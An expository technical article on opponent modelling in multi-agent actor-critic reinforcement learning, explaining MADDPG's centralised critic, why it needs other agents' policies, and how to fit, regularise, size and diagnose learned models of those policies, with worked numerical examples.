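# Learning models of other agents' policies in multi-agent actor-critic training

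## Several agents learning at once, and what the critic needs to know

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in the same environment, such as robots sharing a floor, players on opposing teams, or drones serving one radio network. The value of an agent's action then depends on what the others do, and their behaviour keeps changing because they are learning too. An agent can respond by also learning a model that predicts how each of the others will act.

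MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, judges each agent's actions with a critic network that takes every agent's actions as input. Training with this critic requires predictions of the other agents' actions, which models of their policies can supply. According to Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, few people now use MADDPG itself, but its ideas have spread widely, especially this kind of critic.

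Here, the ego agent is the agent whose learning is under discussion, and an opponent is any other agent in the environment, including a teammate.

### A game in which each agent sees only part

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov game. It has $N$ agents, a set of states, and for each agent $i$ a set of actions and a set of observations. At every time step the environment is in some state $s$. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which may show only part of $s$, and picks an action $a_i$. The agents' actions together, $(a_1, \dots, a_N)$, are called the joint action. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and gives each agent its own reward $r_i$. The game is called "Markov" because this probability depends on the current state and the joint action but not on anything earlier. Rewards may be identical across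 agents, as in a team, directly opposed, or anything in between.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an agent's observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. Each agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t .$$

The $T$ on the summation sign is the last time step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as the same reward now.

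One of Lowe and colleagues' test tasks is a good running example because it has only two agents. A speaker and a listener share a space with three landmarks of different colours, and in each episode one colour is the goal. The speaker observes the goal colour but cannot move and can only emit a symbol at each step. The listener receives the symbol and sees where the landmarks are, but does not observe the goal colour. Both receive a reward that rises as the listener gets closer to the correct landmark. To do well, they have to settle on what each symbol means, since the symbols have no meaning at the start.

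### Actor, critic and stored experience

An actor-critic method trains two networks for an agent. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given situation, usually written $Q$. The actor learns by shifting towards actions with higher estimates, so wrong estimates will teach it wrong behaviour.

Waiting until the end of an episode to learn the true return would be slow and noisy, so the critic learns from its own later estimates. Training moves the critic's estimate for the current step towards the critic target, which is the reward from that step plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next step.

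There is an obvious danger in a network that chases a target computed from itself, because every update moves the target as well. The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy whose parameters $\theta'$ follow the trained parameters $\theta$ at a distance:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta' .$$

Lowe and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01, so each update moves the copy one hundredth of the way toward the current weights. They also keep copies of the actors that they update in the same way.

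The replay buffer stores past experience. Each entry records the agents' observations, their actions, the resulting reward and their next observations. For every update, the learner draws a random batch from the buffer, which lets it reuse each experience many times and reduces the correlation between consecutive samples. This is sound for a single agent in a fixed environment, because an old entry still accurately shows how the environment responds to an action.

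### What goes wrong when each agent learns alone

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each run a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of the scenery. This is independent learning. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what the environment then looks like to agent $i$ in the simple case where every agent sees the full state:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N),$$

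where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$, and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability that the others' policies together give to those actions. The true transition probabilities $T$ never change. But agent $i$ faces an average of them, weighted by how likely the others are to take each action, and those weights move whenever another agent updates its policy. The result is non-stationarity: agent $i$ has to learn the rules of an environment whose rules drift.

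The listener's case shows how this affects a replay buffer. Suppose the three goal colours are equally likely, and the reward is simplified to 1 for heading towards the right landmark and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the speaker emits symbols at random, so when the listener hears symbol A and heads for the red landmark, it is right one time in three. Later, the speaker emits A 90% of the time when the goal is red and 5% of the time for each of the other colours, so the same response to A is right nine times in ten. A critic that trains on equal parts of old and new entries will estimate the value of that response at about 0.62, which is wrong for both periods. If each entry holds only the listener's own observation, action and reward, the critic cannot tell which period it came from.

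Lowe and colleagues state the general form of the problem as an inequality. For an agent that conditions only on its own action,

$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) \neq P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_N)$$

in general, as soon as any opponent's policy differs between the two sides. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts the practical upshot in terms of speed: multi-agent replay goes stale faster than single-agent replay, because an old entry reflects an outdated combination of several policies. Early deep-learning work dropped the buffer altogether or kept only recent data, as *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts. Foerster and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the buffer and repaired it, either by giving obsolete entries less weight or by attaching a "fingerprint"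 to each entry that reveals its age to the value network. Both repairs got replay to work for independent learners in small StarCraft battles.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly from sampled returns and can do without a replay buffer, but their gradient estimates become less reliable as agents are added. Lowe and colleagues consider $N$ agents that each choose between two actions with equal probability and earn a reward only when all their choices match. The probability that a gradient estimated from a sample points in a useful direction is proportional to $0.5^N$, so each added agent halves it. In most samples, the agent chose correctly but another agent did not, so the sample gives no useful information for improving the policy.

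That last point also applies to the speaker–listener task. If the speaker emits the right symbol but the listener walks the wrong way, the speaker gets a poor reward for a good action. Lowe and colleagues suspect that this lack of a consistent signal is the main reason conventional methods fail on the task. They saw listeners learn to ignore the speaker and walk to the middle of the landmarks. This is reasonable if the symbols are noise, but it gives the speaker no reason to make them informative.

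### A critic for each agent that takes in everyone's actions

One could remove non-stationarity by merging all the agents into a single learner that picks the joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Bista calculates that ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, joint actions. The merged learner would also need every agent's observations when it acts, but the listener's difficulty is that it cannot see the speaker's.

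MADDPG uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information from all agents. After training, each agent acts on its own observation alone. The actor-critic split suits this arrangement because only the actor has to run at execution time. The critic is discarded after training, so it can take any input the simulator provides.

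Each agent $i$ has an actor $\mu_i$, which maps its own observation $o_i$ to an action, and a centralised critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The input $x$ contains at least the observations of all the agents, and may include further information about the state. Each agent has its own critic because rewards may differ between agents; in a contest, the same joint action is good for one side and bad for the other. The actors are deterministic, so each outputs one action rather than a set of probabilities. For discrete actions such as the speaker's symbols, Lowe and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax estimator, a smooth approximation to picking one option from a list that lets derivatives pass through.

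The critic trains on batches from a replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$ whose entries hold $(x, x', a_1, \dots, a_N, r_1, \dots, r_N)$, with a prime for the next step. It minimises the squared gap between its estimate and its target:

$$L(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x,a,r,x'}\left[\left(Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y\right)^2\right],$$

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)\Big|_{a'_j = \mu'_j(o'_j)} .$$

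$Q'_i$ is the target copy of the critic and $\mu'_j$ the target copy of agent $j$'s actor. (A reader who goes to the original will find $o_j$ without its prime in the last condition. The next observation must be meant, since the rest of the expression concerns the next step.)

The actor then climbs the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}_{x,a \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right].$$

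This is the chain rule with two factors. The right-hand factor measures how the estimated return would change if agent $i$ altered its action slightly while the other agents' actions stayed fixed. The left-hand factor converts the desired change in action into a change in the actor's parameters. Agent $i$'s action is the one its current policy would choose, and the opponents' actions are those recorded in the buffer.

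In the speaker–listener task, after 25,000 training episodes, the listener reached the correct landmark in 84.0% of episodes under MADDPG and in 32.0% under DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends, which each agent ran independently. The gap is large, but a centralised critic was almost certain to help in this task because the other agent has all the missing information. MADDPG also had access to the other agents' true policies, so the comparison is evidence for the centralised critic but doesn't test learned models of those policies.

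### The stationarity argument

Lowe and colleagues justify the critic's extra inputs with a short argument. If the learner knows the actions of all agents, then the environment is stationary even while the policies change:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_N)$$

for any two sets of policies. The argument follows from the definition of the game. Policies influence the next state only by way of the actions they produce, so once the actions are given, the policies behind them have nothing left to add. This is the same $T$ that sat unchanging inside Murphy's sum; the centralised critic conditions on the terms of the sum and so never has to take the drifting average.

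The old entries in the listener's buffer misled the independent critic only because they left out the goal colour. The centralised critic's entries include the speaker's observation, and therefore the goal colour. An entry such as "The goal was red, the listener set off towards red, the reward was 1" is as true after the speaker has learned its code as it was before.

The equality covers only a single step, from one state and joint action to the next state. A return also depends on how all the agents behave after that step, and Bista still lists non-stationarity and stale replay among the things MADDPG is sensitive to.

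### Where the other agents' policies enter

The critic loss uses five kinds of quantity. The buffer supplies three of them, and the target actors supply the other two.

| Quantity | Where the learner gets it |
|---|---|
| Observations now and next, $x$ and $x'$ | Replay buffer |
| Joint action now, $a_1, \dots, a_N$ | Replay buffer |
| Reward, $r_i$ | Replay buffer |
| The ego agent's next action, $a'_i$ | Its own target actor, applied to $o'_i$ |
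| Each opponent's next action, $a'_j$ | That opponent's target actor, applied to $o'_j$ |

MADDPG requires the other agents' policies only for the critic target, in the last row. Estimating the value of the present joint action and computing the actor's gradient take only recorded data. The critic target estimates the value of the next situation given how the agents behave now, which the recorded data doesn't show.

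The critic's target can be wrong if it uses the opponents' recorded next actions, which a buffer could easily store. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is red and the listener has just received a reward of $-1.2$, the negative of its distance from the red landmark. The stored sequence comes from the period of random symbols, and the speaker's next symbol in it was the one that now means green. Today's speaker would send the symbol for red. The target critic rates the next situation at $-4$ if the speaker's next symbol is the one for red and at $-7$ if it is the one for green, because a wrong symbol will send the listener astray on the following step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the target is $-1.2 + 0.95 \times (-4) = -5.0$ under the current policy and $-1.2 + 0.95 \times (-7) = -7.85$ under the recorded symbol. Training on the recorded symbol would push the critic toward too low a value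 for the listener's good move because of a mistake the speaker no longer makes.

So the listener's critic needs the slowly updated copy of the speaker's current policy. Lowe and colleagues do not consider this a severe requirement, because whoever trains all the agents in one simulator can read every policy. Amato goes further for the fully cooperative case, seeing no reason to learn models of teammates, since the agents' designers can be assumed to have access to all the policies and one critic can serve the whole team. The requirement is a problem when the agents belong to different parties or when a rival's network is inaccessible.

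For that case, Lowe and colleagues have the ego agent learn an approximation of each opponent's policy, called an inferring policy here. Training raises the probability that the approximation gives to the opponent's recorded actions, with an added term that favours randomness. In centralised training each agent sees what the others do, so, as Murphy notes, predicting their actions is ordinary supervised learning. The inferring policy then takes the opponent's place in the last row of the table. The ego agent no longer needs to read the opponent's network, but it still needs the opponent's observations, which are among the inferring policy's inputs.

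### Fictitious play and joint-action learners

Observing other players, estimating their strategies and responding to the estimates is an older idea than reinforcement learning. In 1951 George Brown described it as fictitious play, a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses. Each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as the opponent's strategy and plays the best reply. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players update in turn, whereas nearly all later authors have them update simultaneously. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the procedure solves zero-sum games. It can fail in other games, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave an example with three moves per player in which the estimates never converge.

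Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Their joint-action learner keeps a table of values for joint actions and counts how often the other agents have taken each action. It rates each of its own actions by the average joint value, weighted by those counts. In a game where two agents earned 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, these learners did only somewhat better than independent ones over 100 trials. Claus and Boutilier explain that this average is close to what an independent learner estimates, and *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) repeats that explanation. Claus and Boutilier also found that an agent relying on counts, after long experience of one behaviour, needs a great deal of contrary evidence before it believes in a new one.

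MADDPG with inferred policies has the same two parts on a larger scale, with a critic over joint actions replacing the table and a network replacing the counts. Unlike the counts, the network can predict different actions for different observations. With three equally likely goals, counting the speaker's symbols would give each a frequency near one third, however good the speaker's code became.

### Entropy, KL divergence and total variation distance

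An inferring policy is an estimate, so its user needs a way to measure its accuracy. Three quantities recur in this work, all defined on probability distributions over actions. To illustrate all three, suppose that for some observation the speaker's true policy gives its three symbols the probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and the listener's model of that policy gives them $q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Logarithms are natural.

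Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

The entropy of the speaker's policy is $0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80$. A policy that always emits the same symbol has entropy 0, and one that chooses evenly among three symbols has the maximum, $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The MADDPG model loss includes an entropy term that favours randomness.

KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another:

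$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the example it is $0.236 - 0.081 - 0.069 = 0.085$. Swapping the distributions changes the value, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ equal to 0.092, so a reported KL figure is ambiguous unless its author states the direction. KL divergence also has no upper limit. If the model gave probability zero to a symbol that the speaker sometimes emits, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ would be infinite, however rare the symbol.

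Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For a finite list of actions it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)| .$$

Here the total variation distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2$. The set with the largest difference in probability is the first symbol alone, to which the speaker gives 0.7 and the model 0.5. Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1. If the listener samples the speaker's next symbol from the model to compute the critic target, the sample will differ from the speaker's actual symbol at least 20% of the time, however the two draws are correlated.

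## Fitting a model of another agent's policy

Section 4.2 of *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* sets out the procedure. Agent $i$ keeps a separate network for every other agent $j$. This inferring policy, written $\hat\mu_i^j$, takes $j$'s observation $o_j$ and outputs a probability for each action that $j$ might take. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi_i^j$ to minimise

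$$\mathcal{L}(\phi_i^j) = -\mathbb{E}_{o_j,a_j}\left[\log \hat\mu_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat\mu_i^j)\right].$$

### What the loss rewards

The expectation is an average over recorded pairs of an observation and the action that $j$ took on receiving it. The first term is the log of the probability that the model assigned to that action. It is zero when that probability is one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the loss is very large when $j$ takes an action that the model assigned a probability near zero. The second term is the entropy of the model's output, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss rewards a spread-out prediction.

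In the earlier example, the listener's model gives the speaker's three symbols the probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. A network for discrete actions computes one score per symbol, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Without the entropy term, the derivative of the loss with respect to a symbol's score is the model's probability for that symbol, minus 1 if the speaker emitted it. If the speaker emits the first symbol, the derivatives are $-0.5$, $0.3$ and $0.2$, and a gradient step of size 1 on the scores changes the probabilities to about $(0.68, 0.18, 0.14)$. Over many samples, these adjustments cancel out only when the model's probability for each symbol equals the frequency with which the speaker emits it.

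If the speaker's true probabilities are $p$ and the model's are $q$, the first term of the loss averages $H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. For the speaker in the example, this is $0.802 + 0.085 = 0.887$. Training the model can remove only the 0.085, because the 0.802 comes from the speaker's own randomness. A high loss can therefore come from a bad model or from an opponent whose actions are very random.

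*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), which describes a method for agents that account for their opponent's learning, also fits its opponent model by maximising the log probability of recorded actions, but without the entropy term. It compares this to behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded behaviour by supervised learning.

### One training step

Lowe and colleagues interleave the fitting with the rest of MADDPG. After every 100 new entries in the replay buffer, the learner updates the networks, and for agent $i$ the update goes as follows:

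1. For each other agent $j$, take $j$'s newest samples from the buffer and make a single gradient step on $\mathcal{L}(\phi_i^j)$.
2. Compute the critic target, with the target copies of the inferring policies standing in for the opponents' target actors.
3. Update the critic and then the actor.
4. Move every target copy a small step towards its trained network, including the copy of each inferring policy.

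The newest samples come from policies close to the ones the opponents follow now. Here, as elsewhere in MADDPG, the target copies keep the critic target stable. Without them, an abrupt change in the model would make the critic target jump.

A single gradient step per update is not much training. If episodes last 25 steps, the default in OpenAI's released code, then 25,000 episodes add 625,000 entries to the buffer, and each model receives 6,250 gradient steps. The description of the procedure does not specify how many samples count as the newest. With the batch of 1,024 that Lowe and colleagues use elsewhere, consecutive batches would share about 90% of their samples, and each sample would be used in about ten steps before newer ones replaced it.

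### What the ego agent must be able to see

To fit its model of agent $j$, the ego agent needs that agent's observations and actions, matched step by step, because each training example pairs $o_j$ with $a_j$. It does not need the other agent's parameters, rewards or critic. To model the speaker, the listener needs the goal colour during training, which it cannot see when it acts. To model the listener, the speaker needs the symbol that the listener received and the landmark positions as the listener saw them.

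This method suits settings where the other agent's observations are available but its policy is private. Examples are a simulator that logs everything while one participant keeps its network private, and a group of companies whose robots share sensor logs but not controllers. Modeling a rival in the field that does not share its sensor readings requires a different design.

Some methods avoid the difficulty by assuming that every agent sees the full state, so $o_j$ is the state and the ego agent already has it. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the ego agent knows nothing about the others' policies but sees the full state and everyone's past actions. The opponent model in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* also conditions on the state.

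A smaller mismatch concerns the actions. During training, MADDPG adds exploration noise to each agent's action and stores the noisy action in the buffer. An inferring policy therefore approximates the opponent's policy plus its exploration noise, whereas the original critic target uses the opponent's target actor without noise. This hardly matters when the noise is small, but when it is large, the fitted distribution will be wider than the opponent's policy.

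### What the entropy bonus does to the fit

The entropy bonus biases the model even when data are unlimited. Suppose that for some observation the other agent picks action 1 with probability $p = 0.9$ and action 2 otherwise, and that the model gives action 1 the probability $q$. The expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) + \lambda\left[q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)\right].$$

At the minimum its derivative is zero:

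$$-\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} + \lambda\log\frac{q}{1-q} = 0.$$

The first two fractions combine into $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$. Multiplying through by $q(1-q)$ and moving the last term across gives

$$q - p = \lambda\, q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

When $q$ is above one half, the logarithm is negative, so the fitted probability is below the true one. The bonus moves every prediction towards an even split.

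Lowe and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001. The shift is then so small that 0.9 can stand in for $q$ on the right-hand side, which gives $0.001 \times 0.09 \times (-2.197) \approx -0.0002$ and a fitted probability of about 0.8998. For $\lambda = 0.5$ this shortcut is too crude, but trying $q = 0.79$ gives $0.5 \times 0.1659 \times (-1.325) \approx -0.11$, which is the gap between 0.79 and 0.9. So the fitted probability is about 0.79. The same calculation for other weights gives:

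| $\lambda$ | Fitted probability of action 1 | KL divergence from the true policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8998 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.898 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.879 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.104 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the total variation distance is 0.11, so an action sampled from the model would differ from the opponent's actual action at least 11% of the time, no matter how long training lasted.

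The usual reason for adding an entropy bonus is to keep a model from becoming overconfident when it has little data. If the buffer holds ten records for this observation, there is about a 35% chance that all ten show action 1. In that case, the model trains as though $p$ were 1, and the condition for the minimum becomes $\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{\lambda q}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $q \approx 0.90$, which happens to match the true probability. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the log odds are about 1,000, so a model trained to convergence would assign action 2 almost no probability.

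At the published value of $\lambda$, the bonus is almost harmless but barely protects against overconfidence. In practice, overconfidence is probably limited by taking only one gradient step per update and by using one network for many similar observations. Training the models harder than Lowe and colleagues did is therefore a reason to reconsider $\lambda$. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 reduce accuracy only slightly in this example.

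### Discrete actions

For discrete actions, the model's natural output is a categorical distribution, with one probability per action. It can represent an opponent's policy of any shape, including an even split between left and right or a strong preference for one.

*Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2019) fits such an output without a separate network. It uses cross-entropy against the observed action, which is the first term of the MADDPG loss. In one of its two designs, the learning agent's actor, critic and predictions of the other agent branch off the same layers, so learning to predict the other agent also shapes the features that the actor uses. Both designs earned higher rewards than the same algorithm without the predictions, in a task of carrying an object together and in a two-player version of the game Pommerman.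 The other agents in these experiments did not learn. One teammate wandered with a bias towards the object, and another strongly favoured a fixed path. The paper leaves learning opponents to future work.

### Continuous actions and the Gaussian's weakness

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the network commonly outputs the mean and width of a Gaussian, as in Zhang and colleagues' models of each opponent. A simpler option is to output one number and minimise its squared distance from the recorded action, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian of fixed width. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) does this in a donation game where agents decide how much to give to partners with good or bad reputations. Its learner reached 99% of the payoff under full cooperation, the same as a learner that could read the opponents' policies. Predicting a single number suits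 this game because the opponents follow fixed rules that map each observation to one amount.

A single Gaussian is a poor model of an opponent that switches between two distinct actions. Suppose the opponent swerves left ($-1$) or right ($+1$) equally often on the same observation. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its most likely action is to go straight ahead, which the opponent never does. A critic target computed at the mean would therefore evaluate a situation that does not arise. Sampling from the model helps little, because only about 10% of samples land within 0.1 of either real action.

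Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. Recent work finds the same problem in policies that agents learn for themselves. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a navigation task with symmetrically placed goals, an agent with a Gaussian policy barely moves when it is midway between opposite goals. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a case with good actions at $+\beta$ and $-\beta$, where the Gaussian policy stays centred on zero and its variance only shrinks.

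A MADDPG opponent has a deterministic actor, so at any moment it has one preferred action for each observation, and a Gaussian around that action describes its behaviour well. The action distribution can still have two peaks if the training data mix an older policy with a newer one, or if the model lacks something the opponent can see. It can also have two peaks if the opponent uses the policy ensembles that Lowe and colleagues propose in the MADDPG paper, in which an agent holds two or three sub-policies and picks one at random for each episode. Human opponents and scripted opponents that randomise can produce two peaks as well.

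The length of a time step also matters. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) gives a constructed example in which 128 runs start from one point and pass an obstacle on either side, although the action at every step comes from a single Gaussian. A small random deviation at the start grows into a different route. Similarly, once a rival has begun to lean left, its next observation includes its new position, so its next action is no longer ambiguous. In a game with short steps, a Gaussian may be inaccurate only around the time the rival chooses a side.

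### Richer distributions

The direct remedy is Bishop's mixture density network, which outputs the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians. With two components, it can put half its probability at $-1$ and half at $+1$. A simpler alternative is to divide the action range into bins and use a categorical output. Five bins on each of two axes make 25 outputs, but each further axis multiplies that number by five.

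Robotics researchers use more elaborate models because demonstrations often contain several valid ways of doing a task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of grasping a cup by its handle or its rim, where the average of the two may not be a valid grasp. Some models add a latent variable, a random input meant to represent the choice of strategy. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce an action.

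A model that can represent two peaks doesn't always learn both. The survey notes that one well-known latent-variable method, ACT, fixes its latent variable at the average value when it acts. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block, which could equally well go clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise examples, but in all ten training runs the policy settled on one direction. The favoured direction varied from run to run and accounted for 97.6% of each policy's attempts on average. A denoiser that they computed directly from the demonstrations, with no training, produced both directions about equally, so the imbalance came from training. Matching noise samples to similar actions during training restored much of the balance.

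For a robot this collapse may be harmless. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, with plain regression on 28 benchmarks and found them about equal except on some tasks that demand high precision. Replacing sampled actions with their mean lowered success on the same block-turning task only from 97% to 95%. Pan and colleagues point out that in control any action that works is good enough. That reasoning does not carry over to an inferring policy, which must give the probabilities of the opponent's actions. A model that predicts "left" 97.6% of the time for an opponent that goes left half the time is badly wrong, even though each prediction is an action the opponent might take. For most opponent models, a Gaussian or a small mixture is the better starting point, and anyone using a diffusion model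 needs to check that it has kept all the peaks.

### How many models

If each of $N$ agents models every other agent, there are $N(N-1)$ inferring policies. For $N = 10$ that makes 90, or 180 networks with their target copies. The 90 gradient steps in each round of updates are a greater computational burden than storing the networks. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size Lowe and colleagues use for their policies, has about 5,800 parameters if it takes 20 inputs and gives five outputs, so all 180 hold about a million.

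Much of that work can be redundant. The loss for $\hat\mu_i^j$ uses only $j$'s observations and actions, so nine agents that model agent 10 from the same buffer are fitting the same function nine times. Ten shared models, one of each agent, would be enough instead of 90. All 90 are needed only if the agents keep their data or models separate, in which case each agent trains nine.

A single network can also model several agents if it is given a label for the agent to predict. Lin and colleagues compare this with using one model per opponent, which makes the number of parameters grow in proportion to $N$. The shared network stays the same size and needs only a short learned vector for each opponent. They tested it with 5 to 30 agents, and its performance against one type of opponent stayed between 93% and 95% of the reference. Sharing also pools the data, which helps when opponents behave alike.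 If they behave differently and the network fails to use the label, it makes the same averaged prediction for every opponent.

Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, train one small module for each pairing of agent types, such as a predator watching the prey, and reuse it for every such pair. Giving every agent its own network to predict every agent's actions would require $N \times N \times |A|$ outputs, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, or 500 for ten agents with five actions. Unlike an inferring policy, the modules use two successive observations to infer which actions the other agents have just taken, and the actor receives the result as an extra input.

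One practical advantage of separate models is that the ego agent can rely on some more than others. Zhang and colleagues train the ego agent partly on simulated sequences of up to $k$ steps, and use each opponent's model for fewer of those steps the larger its error is relative to that of the most accurate model. If $k$ is 10 and two models have errors of 0.05 and 0.10, the ego agent uses the more accurate model for all ten steps and the other for the first five, then queries that opponent directly for its actions in the last five.

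An agent can also treat all the others as one opponent with a joint action, as *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) does. The computation this method needs grows steeply with the size of the joint opponent, and the method assumes that the opponents cooperate fully with one another. A categorical output over the joint actions of nine opponents with five actions each would need 1,953,125 entries, compared with 45 in total for nine separate models. But separate models can't represent dependence between the opponents' actions.

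### Faults in fitting and how they show

An overconfident model produces rare but very large losses. When the opponent takes an action to which the model gave probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, but at probability 0.001 it is 6.9. A direct check is to collect all the cases where the model gave some action a probability near 0.95 and count how often the opponent took it. If the opponent took it only 80% of the time on fresh data, the model is too confident. This check needs no extra data collection, because the newest 100 entries in the buffer have not yet influenced the model when the update begins, and the learner can score them just before the gradient step.

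The first place to look for errors in an inferring policy is on observations that the buffer rarely contains. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) fits policies for Connect Four to recorded play by cross-entropy, then tests them against an opponent that deliberately plays slightly poor moves to reach positions missing from the records. Those policies are meant to play well, but an inferring policy is fitted in a similar way and can also be wrong where data is scarce. A larger $\lambda$ or fewer gradient steps can reduce its overconfidence, but only more varied data will make its predictions correct.

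When a model has collapsed to the average action, its predicted mean falls where the opponent seldom acts, and its width is nearly as large as the whole spread of the recorded actions. A histogram of the actions recorded for similar observations will show the two peaks. Comparing the model's loss with that of a mixture also reveals the collapse. Suppose the rival's swerves scatter around $-1$ and $+1$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best single Gaussian then has an average loss of about 1.42, and a two-component mixture about $-0.19$. (The loss can be negative because densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.) To test a diffusion model, one can draw many actions for one observation and count how many fall on each side.

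The third fault comes from data dominated by early random play. Walden and colleagues filled their buffer with 2,000 episodes of uniformly random actions before learning began, and found that experience from the learned policies became a substantial share of it only around episode 3,600. Even then, 56% of the entries in a buffer that had kept everything would be random. If the speaker chose among its three symbols at random during those early episodes and now sends the right one 90% of the time, a model fitted to uniform draws from the buffer would give the right symbol a probability of about 0.58. Such a model is too flat, with entropy close to the maximum and an average loss of roughly 0.6 on the newest entries, against 0.4 for a model fitted to those entries alone.

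Lowe and colleagues avoid most of this by using the newest samples. The problem returns if an implementer trains the inferring policies on the same uniformly drawn batch as the critic, which is tempting because the batch is already in memory. Walden and colleagues instead drew recent entries more often. Their predators did better than with standard MADDPG, but Walden and colleagues monitored only one training run of each method. Stale data remain a problem after the random phase too, because the opponents keep learning.

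### Whether the released code includes policy estimation

OpenAI's main MADDPG repository does not include code for estimating other agents' policies. Its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' open-source project index under *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (MADDPG)*, lists no training option for inferring policies. It links to a separate zip file with the original code for policy ensembles and policy estimation, which OpenAI provides as is. OpenAI restructured the main repository's code after the paper and warns that results may vary from the published ones. That repository is archived and runs on Python 3.5.4 and TensorFlow 1.8, so using either codebase today takes some porting.

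Other versions leave the feature out too. The README of *maddpg pytorch*, a port to the PyTorch library, lists inferring other agents' policies as a part of the paper that it does not implement. In the Machin library's MADDPG, every critic by default sees the outputs of all the real actors. These packages therefore train with the other agents' true policies, and anyone who wants to train without access to those policies has to add the models, their loss and their target copies.

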